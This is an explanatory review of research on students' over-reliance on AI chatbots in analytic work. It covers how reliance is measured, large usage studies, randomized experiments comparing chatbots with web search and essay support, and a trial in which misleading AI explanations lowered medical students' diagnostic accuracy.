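# Over-reliance on AI assistance in learners' analytic work: how it arises and how educators have tried to guard against it

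## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on AI assistance means accepting what an AI system produces without the checking or thinking that the task calls for. In education, these systems are mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text, and they can answer questions and write and explain essays and computer code. Of the 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates who answered the *Gen AI Survey 2026*, run by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI) and the company Kortext, 95% use AI in at least one way and 94% use it to help with assessed work.

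Analytic work here means work in which a learner has to find something out. A student who wants to know why a town's buses run late must turn that into a question data could answer, gather the arrival records, decide which to trust, and draw a conclusion the evidence supports. A medical student making a diagnosis, or a programmer debugging, reasons from symptoms back to a cause and rules out other possible causes. An AI assistant can now do any of these steps, and often all of them in response to a single request. Anthropic mentions in its *AI fluency index* that students use its assistant, Claude, to create reports and analyse lab results.

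### Counting the errors a learner accepts

The most direct way to measure over-reliance is to plant errors in the AI's advice and count how often learners accept them. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave 50 undergraduates 14 Python programming problems, each with a recommendation from a chatbot. The researchers had written the opening recommendations. Eight were sound and six contained a deliberate fault, such as a wrong loop condition or a missing parenthesis. Over-reliance was the percentage of misleading recommendations that a student followed, and under-reliance was the percentage of helpful ones that a student rejected. Appropriate reliance was the percentage of all cases in which a student followed a helpful recommendation or rejected a misleading one.

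An invented example shows how the numbers work. An AI makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and a learner responds like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner accepts | 76 | 15 | 91 |
| Learner rejects | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The learner accepted 15 of the 20 wrong suggestions, an over-reliance rate of 75%, and rejected 4 of the 80 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 5%. The overall acceptance rate, 91%, doesn't show either figure. A second learner who accepted all 80 right suggestions and 11 wrong ones would have the same acceptance rate, with over-reliance of 55% and no under-reliance. A third who accepted 71 right suggestions and all 20 wrong ones would also have an acceptance rate of 91%, despite catching no errors.

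Appropriate reliance has a similar weakness. The first learner scores 81% on it (76 plus 5), only one point more than somebody who accepted everything unread. Right suggestions outnumber wrong ones four to one, so they dominate any figure that pools the two. The problem gets worse as the AI improves. With two errors in a hundred suggestions, blind acceptance scores 98%. Experimenters therefore have a good reason to plant errors, but doing so also limits what their results mean. Six faults in 14 short Python problems is far more than a student would meet with a current model. The over-reliance rate measures how learners respond to errors and doesn't show how often they encounter them.

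Pitts and colleagues also found that over-reliance correlated significantly with students' trust in the chatbot after the task (r = 0.44, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), but not with anything measured beforehand, including programming knowledge and confidence. Students who knew more about programming did tend to make the opposite mistake, rejecting good suggestions, less often. With 50 students and many correlations tested, these findings are tentative and need follow-up.

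Other researchers measure reliance without planted errors. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual measures, including agreement percentage, which is how often a person's decision matches the AI's, and switch percentage, which is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. For numerical estimates, "weight of advice" measures how far a person moves towards the AI's answer. Someone who first guesses 40, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 55 has moved three quarters of the way. Switch percentage and weight of advice both require a first answer, which a learner who goes to the chatbot because the topic is new may not have.

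Zheng and colleagues coded each conversation on four yes-or-no points: whether ChatGPT was correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student adopted its advice, and whether the final answer was right. In 315 conversations from 182 students, they found low reliance overall. But they collected the conversations in autumn 2023, during half-hour quiz sessions, from students who barely knew the tool, so the result is not a reliable description of students today.

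The work described so far treats over-reliance as a failure to catch mistakes. *RelianceScope* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a second definition, in which learners over-rely when they lose agency over their own learning, whether or not the AI is right. It splits each exchange into asking for help and using the reply, and classes the learner as passive, active or constructive at each step, which gives nine patterns. A student who requests the finished code and pastes it in is passive at both steps, while one who asks for a skeleton and builds the rest is constructive at both. Among 79 college students learning to build a to-do application, the most reliant pattern accounted for 44% of the interactions.

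### Performance with the AI and without it

The second meaning matters because a learner who accepts only correct answers may still learn nothing. If a student pastes twenty statistics problems into a chatbot and hands in the twenty correct solutions it returns, the student's over-reliance is zero by the counting method, because none of the accepted answers was wrong. That count does not show whether the student could solve another problem alone.

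Researchers therefore need two more quantities. Assisted performance is how well a learner does a task while the AI is available, and unaided performance is how well the same learner does such tasks once it is gone. One can rise while the other falls. In an hour of practice, a learner working alone might attempt six problems, get four wrong and then correct three of those. With an AI, the same learner might finish ten, all correct, but get much less practice at remembering the material and at noticing and fixing mistakes, which the exam will require. A trial of an AI maths tutor in Turkish high schools found this pattern, with better practice scores and worse exam results.

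Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, sets out the distinction with some notation that helps to keep later results straight:

- *Z* is the assigned condition: the kind of help the system offers, from finished answers through hints and feedback to an evaluation of the learner's own attempt.
- *A* is the realised allocation: which parts of the thinking the learner actually does. Fan treats it as a profile over planning, generating, monitoring, verifying and correcting.
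- *Y* is the immediate output, such as the essay or the solved problem.
- *K₀* and *K₁* are the learner's unaided capability before and after a period of use, and Δ*K* = *K₁* − *K₀* is what the learner gained or lost.

Fan wants *K₁* to include retention over time and transfer to new problems, because a test on the same material five minutes later can make almost any method look better than it is.

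The designer controls *Z*, but only the learner determines *A*, which drives learning according to most theories. A student whose school chooses a tutor that gives only hints can still click through them until the answer appears, while a student with an ordinary chatbot that answers everything may argue with each answer and check it by hand. Among the studies Fan reviews, researchers randomised *Z* in three and *A* in none. Fan therefore calls the idea that outcomes depend on who does the thinking a strong candidate that nobody has yet established. The effects on unaided capability in those studies range from clearly negative to clearly positive, so there is no general law that AI help harms learning.

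### Offloading, bias and difficulty

Cognitive offloading means passing mental work such as remembering, planning or checking to an outside aid. People do it with shopping lists and calculators, mostly to their benefit. For a learner, the benefit depends on which work is offloaded. An engineering student who uses software for arithmetic loses little, but one who uses it to choose the method has offloaded the skill the course is meant to teach.

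Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. Pitts and colleagues connect it to a rough judgement about whether checking is worth the effort. When it doesn't seem to be, people accept the suggestion on a quick impression. Checking is harder for learners because an expert can often see at a glance that something is wrong, while a beginner may have to redo the whole problem to find out. Pitts and colleagues suspect that each accepted suggestion leaves the student more satisfied and more trusting, and so less inclined to check the next one. Their correlations are consistent with this, but they measured trust only at the end and cannot show which came first.

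Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice feel harder but make the learning last longer, such as recalling a fact instead of rereading it. Fan argues that if effort is part of how a skill forms, an AI assistant that removes the effort by default removes some of the learning. Because easier practice feels more productive, learners are also poor judges of their own progress.

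Too little help leaves learners stuck, and too much replaces their thinking, a problem that tutoring researchers call the assistance dilemma. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received directive AI feedback that told them what to change, prompts to reflect, or a blend of the two. The odds that a student would revise the work were about three times as high with directive feedback as with reflective prompts alone, and the blend did best. Novices who got only the prompts often did nothing with them. Because the students revised with the feedback in hand, the trial is better evidence that learners can get too little help than that any of these types of feedback teaches them more.

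### How much students hand over

The largest published study of student AI use comes from Anthropic. In 2025 its researchers took a million conversations from Claude accounts with university email addresses and kept the 574,740 about academic work, all from an 18-day period. According to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*, about 47% were direct, meaning that the student gave an instruction and took the output with little back-and-forth. The researchers also sorted the conversations by Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank thinking skills from remembering and understanding up to evaluating and creating. Creating made up 39.8% and analysing 30.2%, far ahead of applying (10.9%) and understanding (10%). On these figures, students were delegating the higher-level skills that analytic work requires.

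The chat logs are limited evidence of over-reliance. Computer science students made up 38.6% of the users, compared with 5.4% of US students, and the sample skewed towards early adopters. A student who makes a direct request may also be studying honestly, for instance by checking a finished practice exercise. The logs don't show what students did after the chat.

Karidi, Amir and Roll (2026), in *AI in the Wild*, analysed 15,887 student turns from 821 students on six courses at the Technion in Israel. Most requests fell under "understand" and "apply", and "analyse" was rare, which looks like the reverse of Anthropic's result. Differences in labels and courses probably explain much of the gap. Karidi and colleagues classified what the student intended, and their "apply" category included any request to solve a problem or produce a result without an explanation, which is a form of delegation.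 Three of their courses, with most of the students, were in mathematics. The students also chose which chats to submit, for a little course credit, and a language model labelled the data without a check against human coders.

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that students' use of AI depends on the setting. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) examined 12,650 messages from four courses with AI tutors and concluded that students mainly used the tutors to extract answers. Use clustered around deadlines when the tutor was optional, and students pasted in the assignment questions word for word when teachers had built it into the course. The pattern was different in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), where students wrote essays from a science reading while researchers logged their ChatGPT conversations.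 The researchers classed 49% as augmentation (the AI supports the student's work), 26% as automation (the AI does it) and 18% as mixed.

Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, a drop that Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* attributes partly to winter breaks. Because this share changes over time, a single percentage is not a reliable measure of how much students delegate.

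### What different kinds of study can prove

Logs record what learners ask for, but finding out how AI use affects them requires a comparison, and the strongest comes from a randomized trial. Researchers randomly assign some students to get the AI, which makes the groups alike on average in talent, motivation and even traits nobody measured. A later difference beyond what chance would produce can then be attributed to the assignment. Comparisons between styles of use within the AI group are still open to self-selection, because students chose how to use the AI. If those who asked for explanations did better than those who asked for answers, the stronger students may simply have preferred explanations.

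Students often choose for themselves whether to use AI, as in the data from Chinese schools. Researchers can then compare how users and non-users change over time. Suppose users' average score rises from 60 to 64 while non-users' rises from 55 to 63. Users still score higher, but they gained four points less. Comparing gains removes any lasting difference between the groups, but not a difference that appeared during the period. Students who turn to a chatbot because they have begun to struggle would produce the same numbers even if the AI did no harm.

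The evidence is even weaker without a comparison group. Fan examined the chatbot logs and grades of 181 university students and found that they scored much higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. This gap is not clear evidence of over-reliance, because assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, and Fan does not attribute it to AI.

Surveys record what people say about themselves. They cannot show that AI use caused anything, and the self-reports may be inaccurate. In *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) asked students about their own habits and their peers'. Dartmouth (2026) reports that in the national sample of 1,003 US college students, 11% said they use AI to find problem-set answers, while 49% thought their peers do. Students may be understating their own use, overestimating their peers' use,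 or both.

The figures also depend on the question's wording and the age group surveyed. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,017 US teenagers for Common Sense Media (2026). Zimmermann reports in *New research finds AI is a schoolwork assistant for most teens* that seven in ten use AI for schoolwork, and that 63% of those use it to get an answer. In China, 刘, 程 and colleagues (2026) report in *超九成受访大学生将AI作为“全能学伴”* on 1,032 university students surveyed by the newspaper China Youth Daily. About 49% admitted that they habitually rely on AI when they meet a problem, but only about 11% said they use AI-written material with few or no changes.

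A meta-analysis pools many studies into one average effect, and readers tend to treat the result as conclusive. In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University (not the Fan of the framework above) published one of 51 studies that reported a large positive effect of ChatGPT on students' performance. It appeared in Humanities & Social Sciences Communications, not in Nature, as the headline of 404 Media's *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* mistakenly says. Springer Nature, which publishes both journals, retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, citing "discrepancies in the meta-analysis". Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal's inquiries.

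By then, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*, the paper had more than 500 citations and nearly half a million readers. Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, doubted that researchers could have completed enough rigorous studies so soon after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Ilkka Tuomi, another critic, had warned shortly after publication that the analysis seemed to combine incompatible studies, with different kinds of students and teaching methods. Karidi and colleagues' June 2026 paper still cites it despite the retraction, in a background remark about how widely students use AI.

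The retraction removes one piece of evidence but does not show that ChatGPT harms learning. The remaining syntheses include more caveats about the studies they cover. Fan cites a pooled estimate for mathematics education of 0.42 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), with a plausible range from 0.13 to 0.72. That estimate comes with a warning of substantial publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals not to publish disappointing results. In a separate review of 56 studies, only 21% had enough participants to meet a minimum standard of statistical power.

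Averaging results across studies can also mislead, even when every study is sound. If students do 0.8 standard deviations better with the AI in one trial, and 0.2 worse once it is removed in another, the average is a gain of 0.3, which describes neither result. Fan notes that reviewers who kept the two outcomes separate summarized the same literature as "short-term boost, uncertain transfer".

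## Researching an unfamiliar question with a chatbot

In April and May 2023, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer gave 91 students at a German university 20 minutes to research a question for a fictional friend named Paul. He was considering a sunscreen with mineral nanoparticles (tiny grains of zinc oxide or titanium dioxide) but feared that they might harm his health. The study, *Cognitive ease at a cost* (2024), used this question because it was unsettled and unfamiliar, and excluded students of medicine, pharmacy and biology. The researchers randomly assigned 47 students to use Google and 44 to use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. After the 20 minutes, each student wrote Paul a recommendation with reasons, without notes or access to the web pages or chat.

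Before writing, the students rated how demanding the research had been. The questionnaire was based on cognitive load theory, which holds that working memory has limited capacity and divides the demands on it into three types. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented, for example when learners have to pick relevant facts out of irrelevant ones. Germane load is the effort of building an understanding.

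| Average score | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Extraneous load (1–7) | 3.96 | 3.00 |
| Intrinsic load (1–7) | 4.43 | 3.16 |
| Germane load (1–7) | 4.79 | 3.14 |
| Relevant points in the reasons (0–7) | 1.87 | 1.20 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Theory had suggested beforehand that an easier search might either free up capacity for understanding or lead students to process the content less. The students who found the research easier gave fewer reasons, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

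This last measure, which Stadler and colleagues call the quality of the justifications, measures their breadth. Two raters counted how many of seven relevant points each student mentioned, such as that a coating can make the particles safer, that they are dangerous only where the skin is damaged, or that sprays are riskier because people can inhale them. No student mentioned more than four. A student who explained one point carefully scored lower than one who listed three in passing.

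The researchers also expected the ChatGPT users to agree with each other more, because a chatbot gives one answer where a search engine gives many. Of the ChatGPT users, 28 recommended the sunscreen, 7 were neutral and 9 advised against it, compared with 24, 8 and 15 of the Google users. That difference could easily have arisen by chance. In their abstract, Stadler and colleagues also describe the justifications as equally varied, but the test they report covers only the conclusions, and two people can reach the same conclusion for different reasons.

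### How a ready-made summary changes the work

A student using a search engine has to choose search terms, pick among the results and find the relevant passages. The pages often disagree. One might describe mineral sunscreen as harmless while another warns against inhaling the particles, and the student has to work out that both can be true, because people inhale sprays but not creams. Doing so connects the two facts, which should make both easier to recall when writing to Paul. A chatbot can immediately give the conclusion that the particles are generally safe but sprays should be avoided. The student then reads the same conclusion without having compared anything, and has little reason to think hard about any part of it.

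Stadler and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT users made fewer points because they put less germane effort into the research. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. In standardised units, the part of the group difference that ran through germane load was 0.15, and the remainder was 0.19. The researchers call this full mediation because only the first figure was statistically significant. But the second figure is larger, and with a sample of 91 students, it could easily reflect a real effect despite not reaching significance.

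The load ratings are also hard to interpret. The paper's example of a germane-load item is whether it was difficult "to connect the central content with each other", which sounds more like a measure of confusion than of useful effort. Intrinsic load should depend on the topic and on what students already know. Neither differed much between the groups, yet the ChatGPT users rated intrinsic load more than a point lower. They may just have been reporting that the whole task felt easy.

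*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, seven in all with 10,462 participants. They provide a better test because some of them hold the facts constant. In most of them, people learned about a practical topic and then wrote advice to a friend. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that in the first experiment, 1,104 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, used either Google or ChatGPT to read up on planting a vegetable garden.

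The people who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things, and put less thought into their advice. Their texts were shorter and more generic. Melumad (2025) adds in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that independent readers who did not know which tool the writer had used found this advice less helpful and were less likely to adopt it. The texts also resembled each other more than the web searchers' texts did. Stadler and colleagues could not have detected this difference by counting verdicts.

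To check whether ChatGPT had simply given people a narrower set of facts, Melumad and Yun let 1,979 participants type a single query, then showed them all the same prepared information, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. Another experiment compared Google's ordinary results with AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary. The summaries led to poorer advice in both experiments, so neither the facts nor the platform can fully explain the effect.

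Time could still explain the difference. Reading several websites takes longer than reading one summary, and the people with summaries did spend less time learning. The experiments therefore support the claim that a ready synthesis leads to thinner advice, but they do not separate the effect of reconciling sources from the effect of spending more time on the material. This matters to teachers because, if time explains the loss, students could make it up by studying the summary for longer.

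Melumad and Yun also tried a version of ChatGPT that gave live links to its sources alongside each summary, with the same result. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that only about one in four of the roughly 800 participants in this experiment clicked on any link, which helps explain the result. The experiment doesn't show how much the others would have learned if they had read the sources. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer told Science News Explores that following the links or checking the facts would bring some of the benefits of a web search. Melumad plans to study AI tools with "speed bumps" that push users to do more of the work, and an AI built to question students during an investigation would be one such tool.

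All seven experiments have a weakness in how they measure depth. Melumad and Yun inferred it from what participants said about their own learning and from the advice participants wrote, but somebody who knows a good deal and has lost interest will also write a short, bland text. Hedrih points out that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. The friend they were advising was also hypothetical at first, although later experiments found the same pattern with topics that mattered to the participants personally. People with nothing at stake have good reason to settle for the summary, whereas a student preparing for an exam might read more closely.

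Learners who don't compare sources also lose a check on errors. In experiments by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), people who searched with a language model finished faster than those who used an ordinary search engine. Their decisions were about as accurate when the model was right, but they relied too heavily on its information when it was wrong.

### Better essays without a detectable gain in knowledge

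An essay requires planning and revision as well as research, and students can hand over that work too. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 117 university students in China to four kinds of support on a writing task: ChatGPT, a human expert, writing analytics tools, or nothing extra. (The lead author, Yizhou Fan, is not the Aysa Fan who devised the notation with *Z* and *A*.) KQED dates the laboratory sessions to the summer of 2023.

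Essay scores improved most in the ChatGPT group. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in motivation, knowledge gain, or transfer, meaning the use of what they had learned in a new setting. In Aysa Fan's terms, the output *Y* went up, with no detectable effect on the unaided gain Δ*K*.

"No detectable effect" is weak evidence of no effect in an experiment this small. Splitting 117 students into four groups leaves about 29 in each. Comparing two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 0.7 standard deviations or more. ChatGPT could have raised or lowered the students' knowledge by a quarter of a standard deviation, which most teachers would care about, and the researchers would usually have missed it.

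Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as setting a goal, noticing that a paragraph made no sense, or judging whether a draft answers the question. Yizhou Fan and colleagues recorded students' activity as they worked and looked at how often, and in what order, different kinds of self-regulation appeared. Aysa Fan summarises the result as reduced self-monitoring in the ChatGPT group. Yizhou Fan and colleagues called the pattern metacognitive laziness, meaning that learners come to depend on AI, hand it the work of steering and checking, and engage less with those processes themselves.

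For example, a student might paste a draft into a chatbot and ask for a better one. The new draft may well answer the question more directly and earn a higher mark, but the student never had to notice that the old one wandered off the point. In *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, Carrigan (2026) doubts the design of the experiment but thinks the concept of metacognitive laziness is useful. Carrigan worries that students may become more passive in the rest of their work as well as in the tasks they offload.

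The researchers assigned the support at random, so they can attribute differences in logged behaviour between the groups to it. Inferring thought from that behaviour is harder, because activity logs contain events such as clicks, page views and typing, and researchers need rules to infer mental processes from them. Reopening the instructions halfway through an essay might count as monitoring, while rereading a paragraph already on the screen leaves no trace in the log. If a student asks ChatGPT "have I answered the question?", one researcher could reasonably code that as monitoring and another as handing the monitoring over to the chatbot.

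"Laziness" also implies a motive, which researchers can't infer from clicks, and the groups reported similar motivation. The study didn't show that less monitoring harmed students, because the ChatGPT group's knowledge gain was not measurably worse than the other groups'. Students might be harmed later if they stop practising these skills for months, but one laboratory task can't test that.

The meaning of "metacognitive laziness" has since changed. AlphaGalileo's *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence*, a notice about newer research from Hong Kong and Monash University, describes it as a tendency of some students to delegate goal setting, comprehension monitoring and reflective evaluation. This suggests a trait that students bring with them, whereas the 2023 experiment is evidence of a change in behaviour among students who happened to get ChatGPT.

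### An experiment in which students learned more with AI

Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes, economists at Middlebury College in the US, found a more favourable result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. In spring 2025 they recruited 211 undergraduates for "a study on learning", without mentioning AI, and randomly assigned each one an unfamiliar topic: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. On a short initial test, the students got about 30% of the questions right, little better than guessing if each question had four options.

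The students then had up to 35 minutes to learn about the topic and write an analytical essay of about 500 words. Everyone received a link to an introductory text of 1,250 to 1,400 words and could use Wikipedia, the college library and the rest of the web. In half the rooms, students could also use AI, and each computer had a ChatGPT account (running GPT-4o) already open. Two proctors watched each room. Afterwards, all the students took a five-question test without any aids. About a week later, 204 of them came back for a ten-question test and a second essay on the same topic, again unaided.

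| Unaided test | Without AI access | Gain from AI access | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 56.3% correct | 6.7 points | 0.27 |
| One week later | 49.5% correct | 5.1 points | 0.27 |

Access to AI raised scores by a third of a question out of five on the day and half a question out of ten a week later, so about three quarters of the gain in percentage points remained. The standardised gain stayed the same because scores on the longer test were less spread out. These figures cover everyone who was allowed to use AI, though only 68% did. For students who used it because they were allowed to, Contractor and Reyes estimate a same-day gain of 0.40 standard deviations.

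Cheating may explain some of the same-day gain. About 5% of the students without AI were seen by proctors breaking the rules during that test or admitted to it, and AI access raised that rate by 12.6 percentage points. Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating could account for at most about a third of the effect.

The essay scores followed a different pattern from the test scores. While students had access to AI, their essays were only slightly better, and the difference could be due to chance. A week later, when everyone wrote alone, the students who had previously had access to AI scored 0.30 standard deviations higher on style and clarity and 0.26 higher on relevance to the question. They also scored higher on accuracy, use of evidence, organisation and overall quality, but not significantly. An effect on two of five criteria is encouraging, but much less secure than the test results.

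Students with and without AI access both spent about 33 minutes learning and writing. Those with AI reported spending 5.3 percentage points less of that time on writing activities and 4.4 points more on reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task more, by two thirds of a point on a ten-point scale. Contractor and Reyes propose both the shift in time and the greater enjoyment as mechanisms for the learning gain. But the extra reading and searching took only about a minute and a half, which seems unlikely to have produced the gain alone. The quality of ChatGPT's explanations seems at least as likely a cause.

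Contractor and Reyes examined whether the kind of use mattered by comparing the augmentation users, who mostly asked ChatGPT to explain things, with the automation users, who mostly had it produce text. A language model had sorted the students into these groups based on their chats. It put 32% in the automation group, a larger share than in another published tally of the same experiment. An AI detector flagged 54% of the automation users' essay text as machine-written, compared with 21% for the augmentation users.

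| Effect compared with having no AI (standard deviations) | Asked for explanations | Had text generated |
|---|---|---|
| Test, same day | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Essay, with AI | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Test, one week later | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Essay, one week later, unaided | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The essay results are the clearest. Students who used ChatGPT to generate text handed in much better essays at first, but a week later their essays were no better than those of students who had never had AI. Their first essays therefore showed what ChatGPT could write. In the tests, the contrast is much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. One group had only about 36 students and the other 23, and a week later the effects for the two groups differed by only 0.10 standard deviations. Neither effect was statistically significant at the 5% level.

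More importantly, the students chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed from the start. The automation users spent 8% less time on the task overall and 17% less on reading and searching, which could be because they delegated the writing or because they already cared less. The experiment therefore doesn't show that making automation users ask for explanations would raise their scores. Programmers learning an unfamiliar code library split similarly between asking for explanations and delegating, and they too chose their own approach.

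Gains also varied with students' scores on the SAT, the US college admissions test. Students in the bottom quarter gained only 0.06 standard deviations, while those in the third quarter gained 0.40. Middlebury is a selective college and these students had an average grade of 3.68 out of 4, so even the bottom quarter were probably strong by national standards. A class of weaker students might gain less from the same access.

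### Why the results differ

| Experiment | AI condition | Comparison | What the researchers measured | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stadler and colleagues | ChatGPT alone | Google alone | Number of relevant points made | Fewer |
| Melumad and Yun | ChatGPT or AI Overview | Ordinary web results | Written advice and self-reports | Sparser advice |
| Fan and colleagues | ChatGPT | Human expert, writing tools or no extra help | Knowledge gain and transfer | No detectable difference |
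| Contractor and Reyes | ChatGPT plus a set text and the web | A set text and the web | Unaided tests and a second essay | Higher test scores |

Two of these results could reflect the same true effect. Contractor and Reyes's estimate of 0.27 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.51, and Fan and colleagues' groups were too small to detect a gain of that size reliably.

The thinner reasons in the sunscreen experiment and the poorer advice in Melumad and Yun's need another explanation. The most plausible is that the AI did some of the work of finding and reconciling sources that participants would otherwise have done themselves. Stadler and colleagues gave students a chatbot instead of a search engine, and excluded the one participant who used both. The Middlebury students who got ChatGPT also kept everything the other group had. Both Middlebury groups started with a suitable text,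 so there was less finding and reconciling of sources for the AI to take over. A student could read the text and ask ChatGPT for an explanation after getting stuck on a paragraph about how CRISPR cuts DNA.

This is close to what *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* calls hybrid search, in which students use AI to clarify a problem or suggest keywords, then use a search engine to confirm facts and check sources. If summaries do harm because they replace the work on sources, hybrid search should do less harm than a chatbot alone. But no experiment here varied that feature while keeping the topic, students and test the same, so the explanation remains a guess.

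Time and incentives differed too. The Prolific participants could stop whenever they liked, and extra care earned them nothing. At Middlebury, correct answers and better essays earned tickets in a draw for $100 prizes, and nobody could leave for the first 50 minutes, so students gained little by hurrying. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result applies to learning per unit of time. Outside a laboratory, many students use AI to finish sooner, and a student who learns 10% more per minute but studies for half as long learns much less overall. Unequal time explains the sunscreen result less convincingly, since both groups had exactly 20 minutes, though Stadler and colleagues suspect that the ChatGPT users may have needed much less and waited out the rest.

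The tests rewarded different things. Multiple-choice questions about carbon capture have settled answers, and one clear explanation can be enough to get them right. The raters of the letters to Paul gave credit for each separate consideration, which favours students who have looked at several websites with different concerns. A chatbot could plausibly help with the multiple-choice questions and hurt with the letters. The Middlebury essays are some evidence against this, because they also required analysis and judgement, and the students who had used AI wrote essays a week later that were at least as good as other students'.

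The difference in models is the easiest to identify but probably not the most important. The GPT-3.5 that the German students used had no web access and made more mistakes than the GPT-4o of 2025, so they may have had less good material to remember. That cannot explain the results of the experiment in which Melumad and Yun showed everyone the same facts. Both models are now well out of date. A newer one would probably give the Middlebury students better explanations, and would also write them a better essay if they asked.

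## Diagnosing and solving problems when the AI is sometimes wrong

In the experiments with sunscreen and gene editing, the chatbots mostly gave students sound information. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested what happens when the information is false. They randomly divided 111 medical students into three groups of 37 and gave each student 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. Such questions typically describe a patient briefly and ask what is wrong or what to do. The students had completed their foundational courses but had not begun their major clinical rotations, the hospital placements where they learn from real patients.

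One group answered without help. Another received a correct AI-generated explanation with each question, and the remaining group received a misleading one every time. All the explanations had a similar length and format. The researchers designed the misleading ones to be plausible, often by drawing a false conclusion from accurate premises. Solan (2026), in *Study*, gives the results:

| | No explanation | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
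|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (three-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the targeted wrong option | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Misleading explanations cut the odds of a correct answer to about a third of the odds without help, while the two-point gain from correct explanations was not statistically significant. Teng and colleagues conclude that, for these students and this task, AI falsehoods hurt more than correct guidance helped.

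The evidence that misleading explanations did harm is strong. In the group that received them, 91% of answers were wrong, and 70% of those wrong answers were the option the explanation promoted. The promoted option therefore made up about 64% of all answers in that group, compared with about 20% in the group without explanations. On the most persuasive items 82% of students picked the promoted option, and on the less persuasive ones 42% did.

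The lack of benefit from correct explanations is harder to believe. Misleading explanations shifted about 44 in every 100 answers to the option they favoured, but correct explanations shifted only two. Students who can't tell good explanations from bad ones should follow both about equally. The difference may arise because the correct explanations set out the relevant medicine without pointing clearly to an option, while the misleading ones argued for a particular answer. The questions were also extremely hard for these students. If each had five options, guessing would make 20% of answers correct and put 25% of the wrong answers on any particular wrong option. The group without explanations got almost exactly these results. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that correct explanations don't help beginners, though it is good evidence that they follow plausible wrong ones.

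Correct and misleading explanations both raised students' confidence by about half a point, even in wrong answers. Students given correct explanations were still more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those given misleading explanations were about equally confident either way. Students use their confidence to decide which topics to look up again, so a student who feels equally sure of everything may never return to a wrong answer.

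### Why beginners have trouble spotting errors

To reject a wrong explanation, a student has to know something that contradicts it, and a beginner is still acquiring that knowledge. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a statement that a certain change on a heart tracing points to a heart attack. The statement sounds authoritative even when the patient instead has pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart that can produce a similar tracing. A cardiologist would look for the features that distinguish the two conditions. A student who has only just learned what the change means will recognise a correct fact in the explanation and may take it as a sign that the conclusion is correct too.

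Khanna and colleagues argue that advice from people is easier to judge because people hesitate and hedge when they are unsure, while a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. They build this into their mathematical model as an assumption, which is probably too strong because a chatbot can also express doubt. But if the AI is fluent either way and a student treats fluency as a sign of accuracy, its explanations will make both its wrong and right answers more convincing.

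The same problem arises when the AI marks a student's work. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams and sorted the errors into two categories. Errors in the first mainly cause frustration, because students should easily notice them. For example, the AI rejects "0.30€" because the expected answer was 30 cents, or brings birds and fish into a table about owning cats and dogs. The second category, well-written but false explanations of statistical concepts, is more worrying because a student who doesn't yet understand the concept has no reason to doubt the explanation.

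### Students and a model's own mistakes

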